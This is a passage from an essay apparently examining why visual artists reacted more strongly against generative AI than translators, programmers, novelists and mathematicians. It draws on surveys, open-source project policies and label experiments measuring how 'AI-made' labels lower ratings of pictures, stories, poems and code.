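On these figures, writers should have been the angriest and programmers somewhat angrier than artists. But on Upwork, another freelance site, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) found that monthly earnings fell more for freelancers in image-related work (about 9%) than for those in writing-related work (about 5%). The two studies differ in that job posts show how much work clients offer, while earnings show what individual freelancers made. Neither study supports the idea that programmers were unaffected. Young programmers have also done especially badly in ordinary employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll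 records and found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

Most of these losses also came too late to explain the ArtStation protest, except as something that artists feared.

Other evidence does show that competition changes what artists do. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on Pixiv cut their uploads most if they drew subjects, such as Pokémon, that AI users had flooded with pictures. The more exposed illustrators also began avoiding tags common on AI pictures and drawing a wider range of subjects. Uploading to Pixiv is not in itself a paid job, so some were probably competing more for attention than for money.

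Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) is more optimistic. Using job advertisements, it reports that American demand for dedicated creative roles rose, and that the work is shifting from making first versions to choosing among them and answering for the result. But salaried jobs can increase while commissions disappear, and an illustrator who lives on commissions would not benefit. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, suggests that creative work is already being reorganised and that artists may have to work more hours before their pay changes. The illustrators who now redraw clients' AI pictures are probably an example.

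Lost income leaves much of the hostility unexplained. Among the 378 visual artists, 99% disliked AI and 54% said it had reduced their income, so at least four in ten disliked it without reporting a loss. Many of them did expect losses, since 90% of the artists said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn.

Survey evidence counts against explaining the different reactions to AI art and code by saying that artists, unlike programmers, care about more than money in their work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, America, Denmark and India what they valued in their jobs. About a quarter mainly valued the pay and benefits, while a third mainly valued the work for its own sake. One in five would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. These attitudes were spread evenly across income levels and between white-collar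 and blue-collar workers. The results also make it plausible that people would resent AI even if they were fully compensated.

### Why few people noticed the translators

In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed 787 of its members. Translators were more likely than illustrators to say they had already lost work to generative AI (36% against 26%) and that it had reduced their income (43% against 37%).

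Translators had been losing work to machines for years by then. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions where people used Google Translate more and less heavily. They estimated that without its spread, the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Developers had also trained translation software on human translations, including millions of sentences from public bodies such as the European Parliament. So translators had experienced both lost work and the use of their work as training data, the two wrongs people usually cite to explain artists' anger, before artists did.

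When the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced in 2024 that it would test AI translation on a few commercial novels, translators' associations condemned the plan. But there was no protest like the one artists held on ArtStation, and the general public barely reacted.

One reason is that the change was gradual. Google Translate began in 2006 with clumsy results, and each improvement seemed minor. Translators moved, one client at a time, from translating texts to correcting a machine's draft, usually for a lower rate. Artists, by contrast, saw good AI pictures arrive within a few months, on a page they all looked at.

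Another reason is that readers can't see a translator's skill. People who need a translation generally can't read the original, so they can't tell an inspired solution from an adequate one. Many publishers leave the translator's name off the cover, and a reader who loves a foreign novel praises its author. The public also wanted the free, instant help that machine translation gave them with foreign menus, letters and websites. Most people using Google Translate would never have hired a translator. Most of YouGov's respondents were also comfortable with AI subtitles for films.

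The case of translators is strong evidence against the view that public reaction follows lost income. It fits the view that people react to skill they can see. It also fits the view that people want a human author, since readers still regard the novelist as the author of a translated book, so it doesn't help us choose between the two.

### Programmers and writers start to refuse

A second study of tweets also found that writers were uneasy early on. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, using a language model to infer users' occupations from their profiles. People in programming-heavy jobs joined the discussion earlier. Those in writing-heavy jobs joined later and were less likely to be positive, while those in mathematical jobs were more positive.

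In a widely shared tweet on 10 December 2022, three days before the ArtStation protest, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors reacted angrily. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the discussion of ChatGPT became more negative mainly because sceptics joined it, and less because enthusiasts changed their minds. Trends in online opinion, including the apparent calm of writers in 2022, may therefore partly reflect who was posting.

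Writers became better organised later. In June 2025 a group of authors including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff published an open letter asking American publishers to promise never to release books created by machines. They also asked publishers to hire only human narrators for audiobooks, a demand on behalf of another profession. In Britain the illustrators' association and four other creators' organisations issued a joint report based on evidence from more than 10,000 people working in illustration, writing, music, photography and performance, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*.

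Readers have become angry about text when they found or suspected AI writing in particular books. In 2025 readers of a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald found a note from the AI saying it had rewritten a scene to match the style of J. Bree, another novelist. Prose doesn't usually reveal whom it imitates, but this note did, and readers reacted much as Mengert's admirers had. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers accused it of containing AI writing. Ballard denied using AI to write it.

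Literary awards have also restricted AI. In December 2025 the organisers of the Nebula Awards, for science fiction and fantasy, first proposed that authors should disclose their use of language models. After members protested, they barred any work written even partly with one. A month earlier, New Zealand's main book awards had disqualified two books because their covers were made with AI, although nobody claimed that AI had been used to write them. The publisher said the covers were finished before the rule on AI came in. These disqualifications are hard to reconcile with the idea that creative workers defend only their own field.

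Programmers began refusing AI in open-source projects, where unpaid volunteers called maintainers review the changes that strangers send in. In April 2024 Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, followed in June 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project's leaders thought nobody could honestly certify this for the output of a model trained on other people's programs. Their concern is close to the artists' complaint about training, but it was a legal one, and they may not have been angry.

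Other maintainers mainly objected to having their time wasted. At the end of January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after people flooded the project with plausible but worthless AI-written reports. He had earlier praised a researcher who used AI tools to find real bugs in curl, so he was not against AI as such. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system, accepts AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it and says which tool helped.

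Several of these objections should weaken as the tools improve, and a maintainer who gets a correct, well-tested change from an agent has less to complain about than in 2025. But the amount of reviewing will not fall while agents open so many pull requests and a person has to read every one that a project accepts. People spend a second or two scrolling past an AI picture, while a volunteer can spend an evening on an AI contribution, which may be why programmers' anger first became organised among maintainers.

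Most programmers still use AI, and thousands of open-source projects have no such rule, so these refusals don't show that programmers in general have turned against it. The surveys here also don't separate dislike of agents from distrust of their results, so it is unclear whether senior programmers with secure jobs resent agents as much as the skill view implies.

### Mathematicians and the value of understanding

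Mathematics is a harder test because it takes rare skill that hardly anyone outside the field can see. Most research mathematicians also earn university salaries rather than selling proofs to clients, so AI threatens their income less directly than an illustrator's. If organised protest required visible skill or lost commissions, mathematicians would not have protested.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks, or tests, to show off their models, which they said harms mathematics. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding.

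Suppose a question has been open for 80 years, and mathematicians trying to answer it have built methods that now serve three other fields. If a machine settles the question with a correct proof that nobody finds illuminating, people know one more fact but may lose the reason to go on developing methods. Having a computer certify every step would not prevent that loss, so more reliable proofs would not satisfy the medallists, though proofs that people could learn from might.

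Thousands of mathematicians have signed another text, the Leiden Declaration. It reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). AI companies disagree about credit, with OpenAI signing papers as a company and Anthropic listing its model Claude as an author. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, so mathematicians, like programmers and novelists, are using tools that many of them have doubts about.

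The artists' charge of theft has no exact counterpart in mathematics. Mathematicians publish theorems so that others can use them without asking, much as open-source programmers do with code, and they expect a citation in return. The illustrator Mengert wanted her name taken off the machine's work, while mathematicians want human names to stay on theirs, but both complaints are about who counts as the maker.

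The medallists' complaint is closer to the loss of meaning that Gans models. An AI company that announces a proof of a famous problem gives the whole profession the kind of demonstration he describes. The announcement also helps the company's business, because a famous problem impresses investors and customers who could not follow the proof.

The twenty-five medallists are unrepresentative of mathematicians because they have more standing to lose than anyone else in the field. They earned it partly by solving famous problems, so a critic could read their statement as an attempt to protect their status. The thousands of signatures on the Leiden Declaration make that reading less convincing for the complaint about credit than for the one about understanding. The wider public has shown little sign of sharing either concern, as the skill view predicts for work that few people can see. That view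 allows for experts who mind losing standing among their colleagues, but it does not explain why the medallists would rather wait for a proof they can understand than have a correct one now.

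## What experiments show about effort, skill and knowledge of training

Surveys record what people say about AI work in general, while label experiments test how being told that AI made a particular picture or poem changes people's view of it. Researchers give everyone the same item, tell a randomly chosen half that a person made it and the other half that AI did, and compare the ratings. Because the item is identical and the labels are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from what people believe about the maker rather than from flaws in the work.

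Participants in label experiments are usually paid volunteers who spend a few minutes on something they didn't choose, and they have no commissions to lose. Rating a picture half a point lower is also a much weaker reaction than joining a protest. These experiments are therefore a fair test of the skill and authorship views as accounts of public taste, but they can't test the economic view. They test the consent view only if participants learn something about training.

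### How big a penalty is

Researchers use different rating scales, so they often convert their results to a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 Americans each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. Above the story, some readers saw the name J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", others saw Claude's name, and the rest saw no author. Readers then rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

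1. The combined ratings averaged 4.72 under the human label and 4.52 under the AI label, a gap of 0.20 points.
2. The standard deviation across the two groups was about 1.42 points.
3. So d = 0.20 / 1.42 = 0.14.

If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 54% of the time. If the label made no difference, this would be 50%. Researchers conventionally call an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which correspond to about 56%, 64% and 71%.

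Only 160 people saw one of the two labels, which is too few to measure such a small effect. Their ratings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for AI stories (d of about 0.17 in AI's favour) to a nearly medium penalty (0.45). Todasco and Cesare therefore neither confirmed a penalty nor ruled out one of the size that larger experiments have found. They had already excluded 43 of their 300 recruits, who couldn't remember whom the label had named as the author, so some readers evidently pay little attention to who wrote a short story.

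### Pictures

In label experiments from 2023, people liked identical pictures less, and thought them less profound and less valuable, if they believed AI had made them. The same researchers found that viewers assume AI pictures take less effort. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also from 2023, adds a third label for work that an artist made with the help of AI. On average, people valued this work less than human-made art but more than AI-made art.

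A meta-analysis by De Rooij (2025), *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, averaged the results of many experiments like these. The AI label had a small negative effect on feelings such as liking and awe (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgements about meaning, such as how creative, profound or skilful a work is (26 studies). It also slightly lowered ratings of basic visual qualities such as colour (six studies). The label seems to change what people think a picture means more than how much they enjoy looking at it.

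Results varied a good deal between studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that online experiments found a stronger bias than laboratory and gallery experiments did. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments describe AI as an autonomous artist, which is not how artists normally use it, and that this description may provoke a stronger reaction than real AI-assisted work would.

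Older participants in the experiments penalised AI pictures more than younger ones did, but Pew's poll found the reverse for AI paintings. Perhaps young people disapprove of AI art on principle but do not mark down an actual picture by much. Their attitudes may also have hardened between the end of the experiments in September 2024 and Pew's poll in June 2025.

*Where does the bias begin?*, a 2026 set of experiments, tested whether the penalty for art labelled AI-made depends on having time to think. Under a heavy mental load, participants rated artworks labelled human-made 5.39 on average and those labelled AI-made 5.27 (d = 0.10). When they could look carefully, the gap grew to 0.45 points (d of about 0.4). People who scroll quickly past AI pictures may therefore mind them much less than people who stop to consider who made them.

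### Poems, stories and news

In the first evidence on stories, from March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that revealing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people judged short stories. They continued their experiments until June 2024 and, after 16 of them, had changed their minds. On average, readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower when they believed AI had written it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. If these ratings were spread like those in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the effect size (d) would be about 0.2.

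Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how Raj and colleagues tried to eliminate the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated. In experiments with 27,491 participants in total, they varied whether the text was poetry or prose and whether its characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. They also used prize-winning stories written by people and told some readers that AI wrote them. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment, however, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label did not reliably change how many did.

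The effect was larger for poems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which people read five poems by poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five by ChatGPT in the styles of other poets. Participants who were told that a named poet had written each poem rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who were told that an AI program had. Part of that gap may be due to the poets' fame. A third group, who were told nothing about who wrote the poems, rated the AI poems higher than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18) and were more likely to think a person had written them.

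For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in many styles. Haverals then asked 556 people to evaluate both sets of passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels shifted judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human (h = 0.28, where h is the counterpart of d for percentages). Thirteen AI models that did the same task showed a bias two and a half times as strong, which Haverals suggests they learned from human culture during training.

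There is less evidence on factual writing. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI labels made news headlines less credible. That result concerns trust, so it doesn't show whether readers admire a well-written article less when it is labeled as AI-generated.

### Good code from an engineer who seems less able

In the best experiment on code, described in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of Python code and were asked about both the code and the engineer who had supposedly written it, either with or without AI assistance. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) and further figures from Dataconomy give the details.

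Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 for an engineer who had not (d = 0.31). But they rated the code almost the same (6.90 against 7.02, a gap that could easily be chance). The authorship view would predict this pattern because the code works equally well whoever wrote it. The skill view would also predict it, because the engineer can no longer take full credit for the skill.

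The penalty was twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41). It came from engineers who did not use AI themselves. They took off 0.90 points, while engineers who used AI showed no reliable difference in their ratings. If using a code assistant makes people more tolerant of others who use one, programmers' wide adoption of these tools may help explain why they seem calm about them. But people who look down on AI users are also less likely to become users, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

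This penalty also applies outside programming. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes an experiment in which 1,215 people read about imaginary employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They judged the employees who used AI to be lazier, less competent and less independent than those in the other two groups, whatever the job. People would presumably judge an illustrator who admitted using an image generator in a similar way, in addition to any fall in their rating of the picture.

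Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers a solution to a problem they had just attempted. They told all of them that AI had written it, so the study has no comparison with code labeled as human-written. Programmers at all levels of expertise used more of the code when it came with explanatory comments, which suggests that they cared about understanding it.

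### Whether pictures suffer a larger penalty

No published experiment seems to have applied the same design to a picture, a piece of writing and a program, and no meta-analysis compares the three. De Rooij's meta-analysis covers only visual art. The nearest attempt is *Defending humankind*, whose four experiments had 1,708 participants in total. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that an AI label reduced people's awe at a piece of music in the first experiment and at paintings in later ones. The penalty therefore isn't confined to pictures, but these results don't show in which medium it is larger.

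Until someone runs that comparison, we can only set separate studies side by side.

| Study | What people judged | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| De Rooij | How much they liked a picture | Small |
| De Rooij | A picture's meaning, creativity and skill | Moderate |
| *Where does the bias begin?* | How much they liked an artwork, after careful viewing | d of about 0.4 |
| Porter and Machery, reanalysed by Chen and colleagues | How good a poem was | 0.81 points out of 7, against a named poet |
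| Raj and colleagues, all 16 experiments | Creative writing | 6.2% lower, d of perhaps 0.2 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Short stories | d of 0.14, possibly zero |
| Haverals | Literary passages | h of 0.28 |
| Dataconomy | The quality of code | No reliable effect |
| Dataconomy | The competence of the engineer | d of 0.31 |

The penalties for AI pictures and AI text overlap in size, and differences in scales, labels and dates could easily explain the gaps between them. So these experiments give little reason to think that the public penalizes AI pictures much more than AI writing. Code is different, because the engineers who reviewed it in the experiment gave lower ratings to the person but not to the work. Nobody has tested whether ordinary users think less of an app when they learn that AI wrote it.

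### Whether perceived effort carries the penalty

Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under the AI label. Readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who believed that Claude had written it (a correlation of 0.37). This correlation doesn't establish that an AI label reduces enjoyment by making the work look effortless.

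Researchers usually test this kind of claim with a mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a part that passes through perceived effort and a part that doesn't.

1. The AI label lowered the logarithm of the guessed time by 2.48, which means that readers guessed about a twelfth as long.
2. Among readers who saw the same label, enjoyment was 0.40 points higher for each extra unit of that logarithm.
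3. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.99 points of enjoyment through perceived effort.

But readers enjoyed this story about as much under either label (4.88 for AI and 4.79 for the human). If guessed writing time affected enjoyment as much as estimated, the AI label must also have raised enjoyment by 1.11 points in some other way, and it is hard to imagine how. The simpler explanation is that some readers enjoyed the story first and then guessed that it must have taken a long time. Readers were randomly assigned a label but formed their own guesses about the time, so the second step may measure the effect of enjoyment on the guess and not the other way round.

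Chen and colleagues have good evidence that people reason backwards from liking a picture to believing a person made it. They analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made and then named a favourite. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone and how often that reader answered "human". The effect was the same size when AI had made the favourite. Among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it.

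The blog's readers are not typical of the public, and they chose their favourites after judging which pictures were human-made, so some may have chosen only from those. But in Porter and Machery's experiment, the group without labels rated each poem before guessing its author, and the pattern was similar. If liking a work makes people think a human made it, it could also make them think it took more effort, skill or feeling. So a mediation analysis based on people's answers about these qualities can't show that the qualities caused the liking.

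Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what they tell each participant about effort, as in the original experiments on the effort heuristic. They could tell some viewers that an AI picture took ten seconds and others that someone spent 40 hours steering the model towards it. Todasco and Cesare recommend manipulating effort directly, and *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* lists as an open question whether information about time and effort reduces the aversion to AI art.

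The experiments on collaboration come closest to testing the effort explanation, because a person who works with AI presumably puts in more effort than one who leaves the work to it. People rated pictures labeled as collaborations between those credited to a person alone and those credited to AI alone, as the effort explanation predicts. But Raj and colleagues' readers judged a story labeled as written by a person with AI as harshly as one credited to AI alone. Neither collaboration label specified how much time the person had spent, so these results are only suggestive.

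### Skill, authenticity and a human maker

Perceived skill is harder to isolate than effort. De Rooij's meta-analysis groups it with profundity and creativity, so the moderate effect could come from any of the three. Making the same picture look more or less skilful while keeping its maker the same would separate them, but none of these experiments did that.

Raj and colleagues think authenticity best explains the penalty. Readers rated AI-labelled writing as less authentic, and this accounted for the whole penalty in every experiment that measured authenticity. This is also a mediation analysis, and it has a second weakness. Calling a poem inauthentic comes close to saying that no person wrote it, so readers who rated authenticity may partly have been restating the label.

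The researchers also tried to change readers' beliefs about AI. Some readers first read an article about its impressive emotional abilities, and others learned its name and gender. Neither reliably reduced the penalty for AI writing. The authorship view predicts these failures, since giving a machine a name doesn't make it a person with something to say. However, the penalty was no larger when readers judged a text as art than when they judged its coherence and logic. In the skull poster experiment, by contrast, people's preference for a human designer halved when the poster had a practical use. The results may differ because asking whether a short story is coherent doesn't give it a practical use, whereas a poster in an anatomy lesson has one.

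In the third experiment of *Defending humankind*, only participants who strongly believed that creativity belongs to humans felt less awe at paintings labelled as AI-made. The researchers measured this belief but did not assign it, so it might be part of a wider dislike of technology.

### Telling people how the model learned

Researchers have directly manipulated only one of the explanations, knowledge of training. The neuroscientist Ionela Bara and colleagues did so in three experiments with 100 people each, which Bara describes in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

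In the first, participants saw 40 pictures that DALL-E 3 made in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half saw only the pictures, while the others also read a short text explaining that the algorithm had learned from a large collection of art images, paired with descriptions such as the artist's name, and could make new images from prompts. Everyone rated how much they liked the pictures, and how acceptable it was to make them with AI, earn money or prestige from them, and call them conventional art.

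The text did not mention copyright, permission or payment, but people who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone gained money or acclaim from them. Bara writes that the pictures' aesthetic appeal did not change. But according to the abstract of the paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, appeal also fell in contexts such as financial gain. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small fall in liking. The safest conclusion is that learning about training affected people's moral judgement more clearly than their taste.

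In the second experiment, participants also read that some of the pictures had been successful, for instance that galleries had exhibited them or people had bought them. This did not make the pictures more acceptable to people who knew how the AI worked.

The third was a speeded test, meant to catch reactions before people can reflect. Participants, who had read nothing about AI, saw Impressionist paintings with pairs of labels such as "AI art" and "good", and pressed a button quickly if the labels fitted or held back if they didn't. Someone with a gut dislike of AI art should pair it more easily with "bad". Bara and colleagues found no strong tendency of this kind, and concluded that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time. This agrees with the finding that a heavy mental load nearly removes the penalty.

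Zhou and Kawabata (2023), in *Eyes can tell*, seem to disagree. They found that viewers looked longer at paintings they thought were human-made, but did not rate them higher. But these viewers decided for themselves who had made each painting, so they may have looked longer at the paintings that interested them and then credited those to people, much as the blog's readers did with their favourites.

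Bara's result is the best experimental support for the copying explanation. It suggests why artists, who knew in December 2022 how the models had learned, were angrier than members of the public who had only seen the pictures. But the text described prompting as well as training, so some readers may have objected to how easy prompting sounded. A better comparison would give a third group the same text about a model trained only on pictures that artists had licensed for the purpose. If that group objected just as much, copying could not be the reason.

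Bara and colleagues did not test text or code. Language models were also trained on the work of named authors, so explaining this to people might make an AI novel seem just as unacceptable as an AI picture. Knowledge of training would then explain why people object to generative AI, but it would explain the stronger reaction to pictures only if people knew more about how image models were trained than about how language models were.

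### Workers who use AI less when someone is watching

Most label experiments ask people to judge someone else's use of AI. Almog (2026, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) tested how the fear of such judgements changes what workers do. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave their own answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would review their results, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at double the pay.

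Workers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They hurt their own results to avoid looking dependent on AI, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Assuring the specialist that everyone had a strong record, and telling workers about this assurance, did not help.

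To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI. Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

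Sorting images is not creative work, and nobody in this experiment had a craft to defend. But it suggests another reason programmers took up AI so readily, which is that others were less likely to notice. Code that a programmer accepted from Copilot in 2022 looked ordinary, and colleagues usually couldn't tell, while an artist who posted an AI picture on ArtStation that year was much more likely to be found out. Programmers also worry about being seen to use AI. In a survey of 919 engineers by the researchers who ran the code-review experiment, those who expected their manager to think less of their ability for using AI were less likely to use it. Coding agents make AI use harder to hide, since they open pull requests that colleagues have to review.
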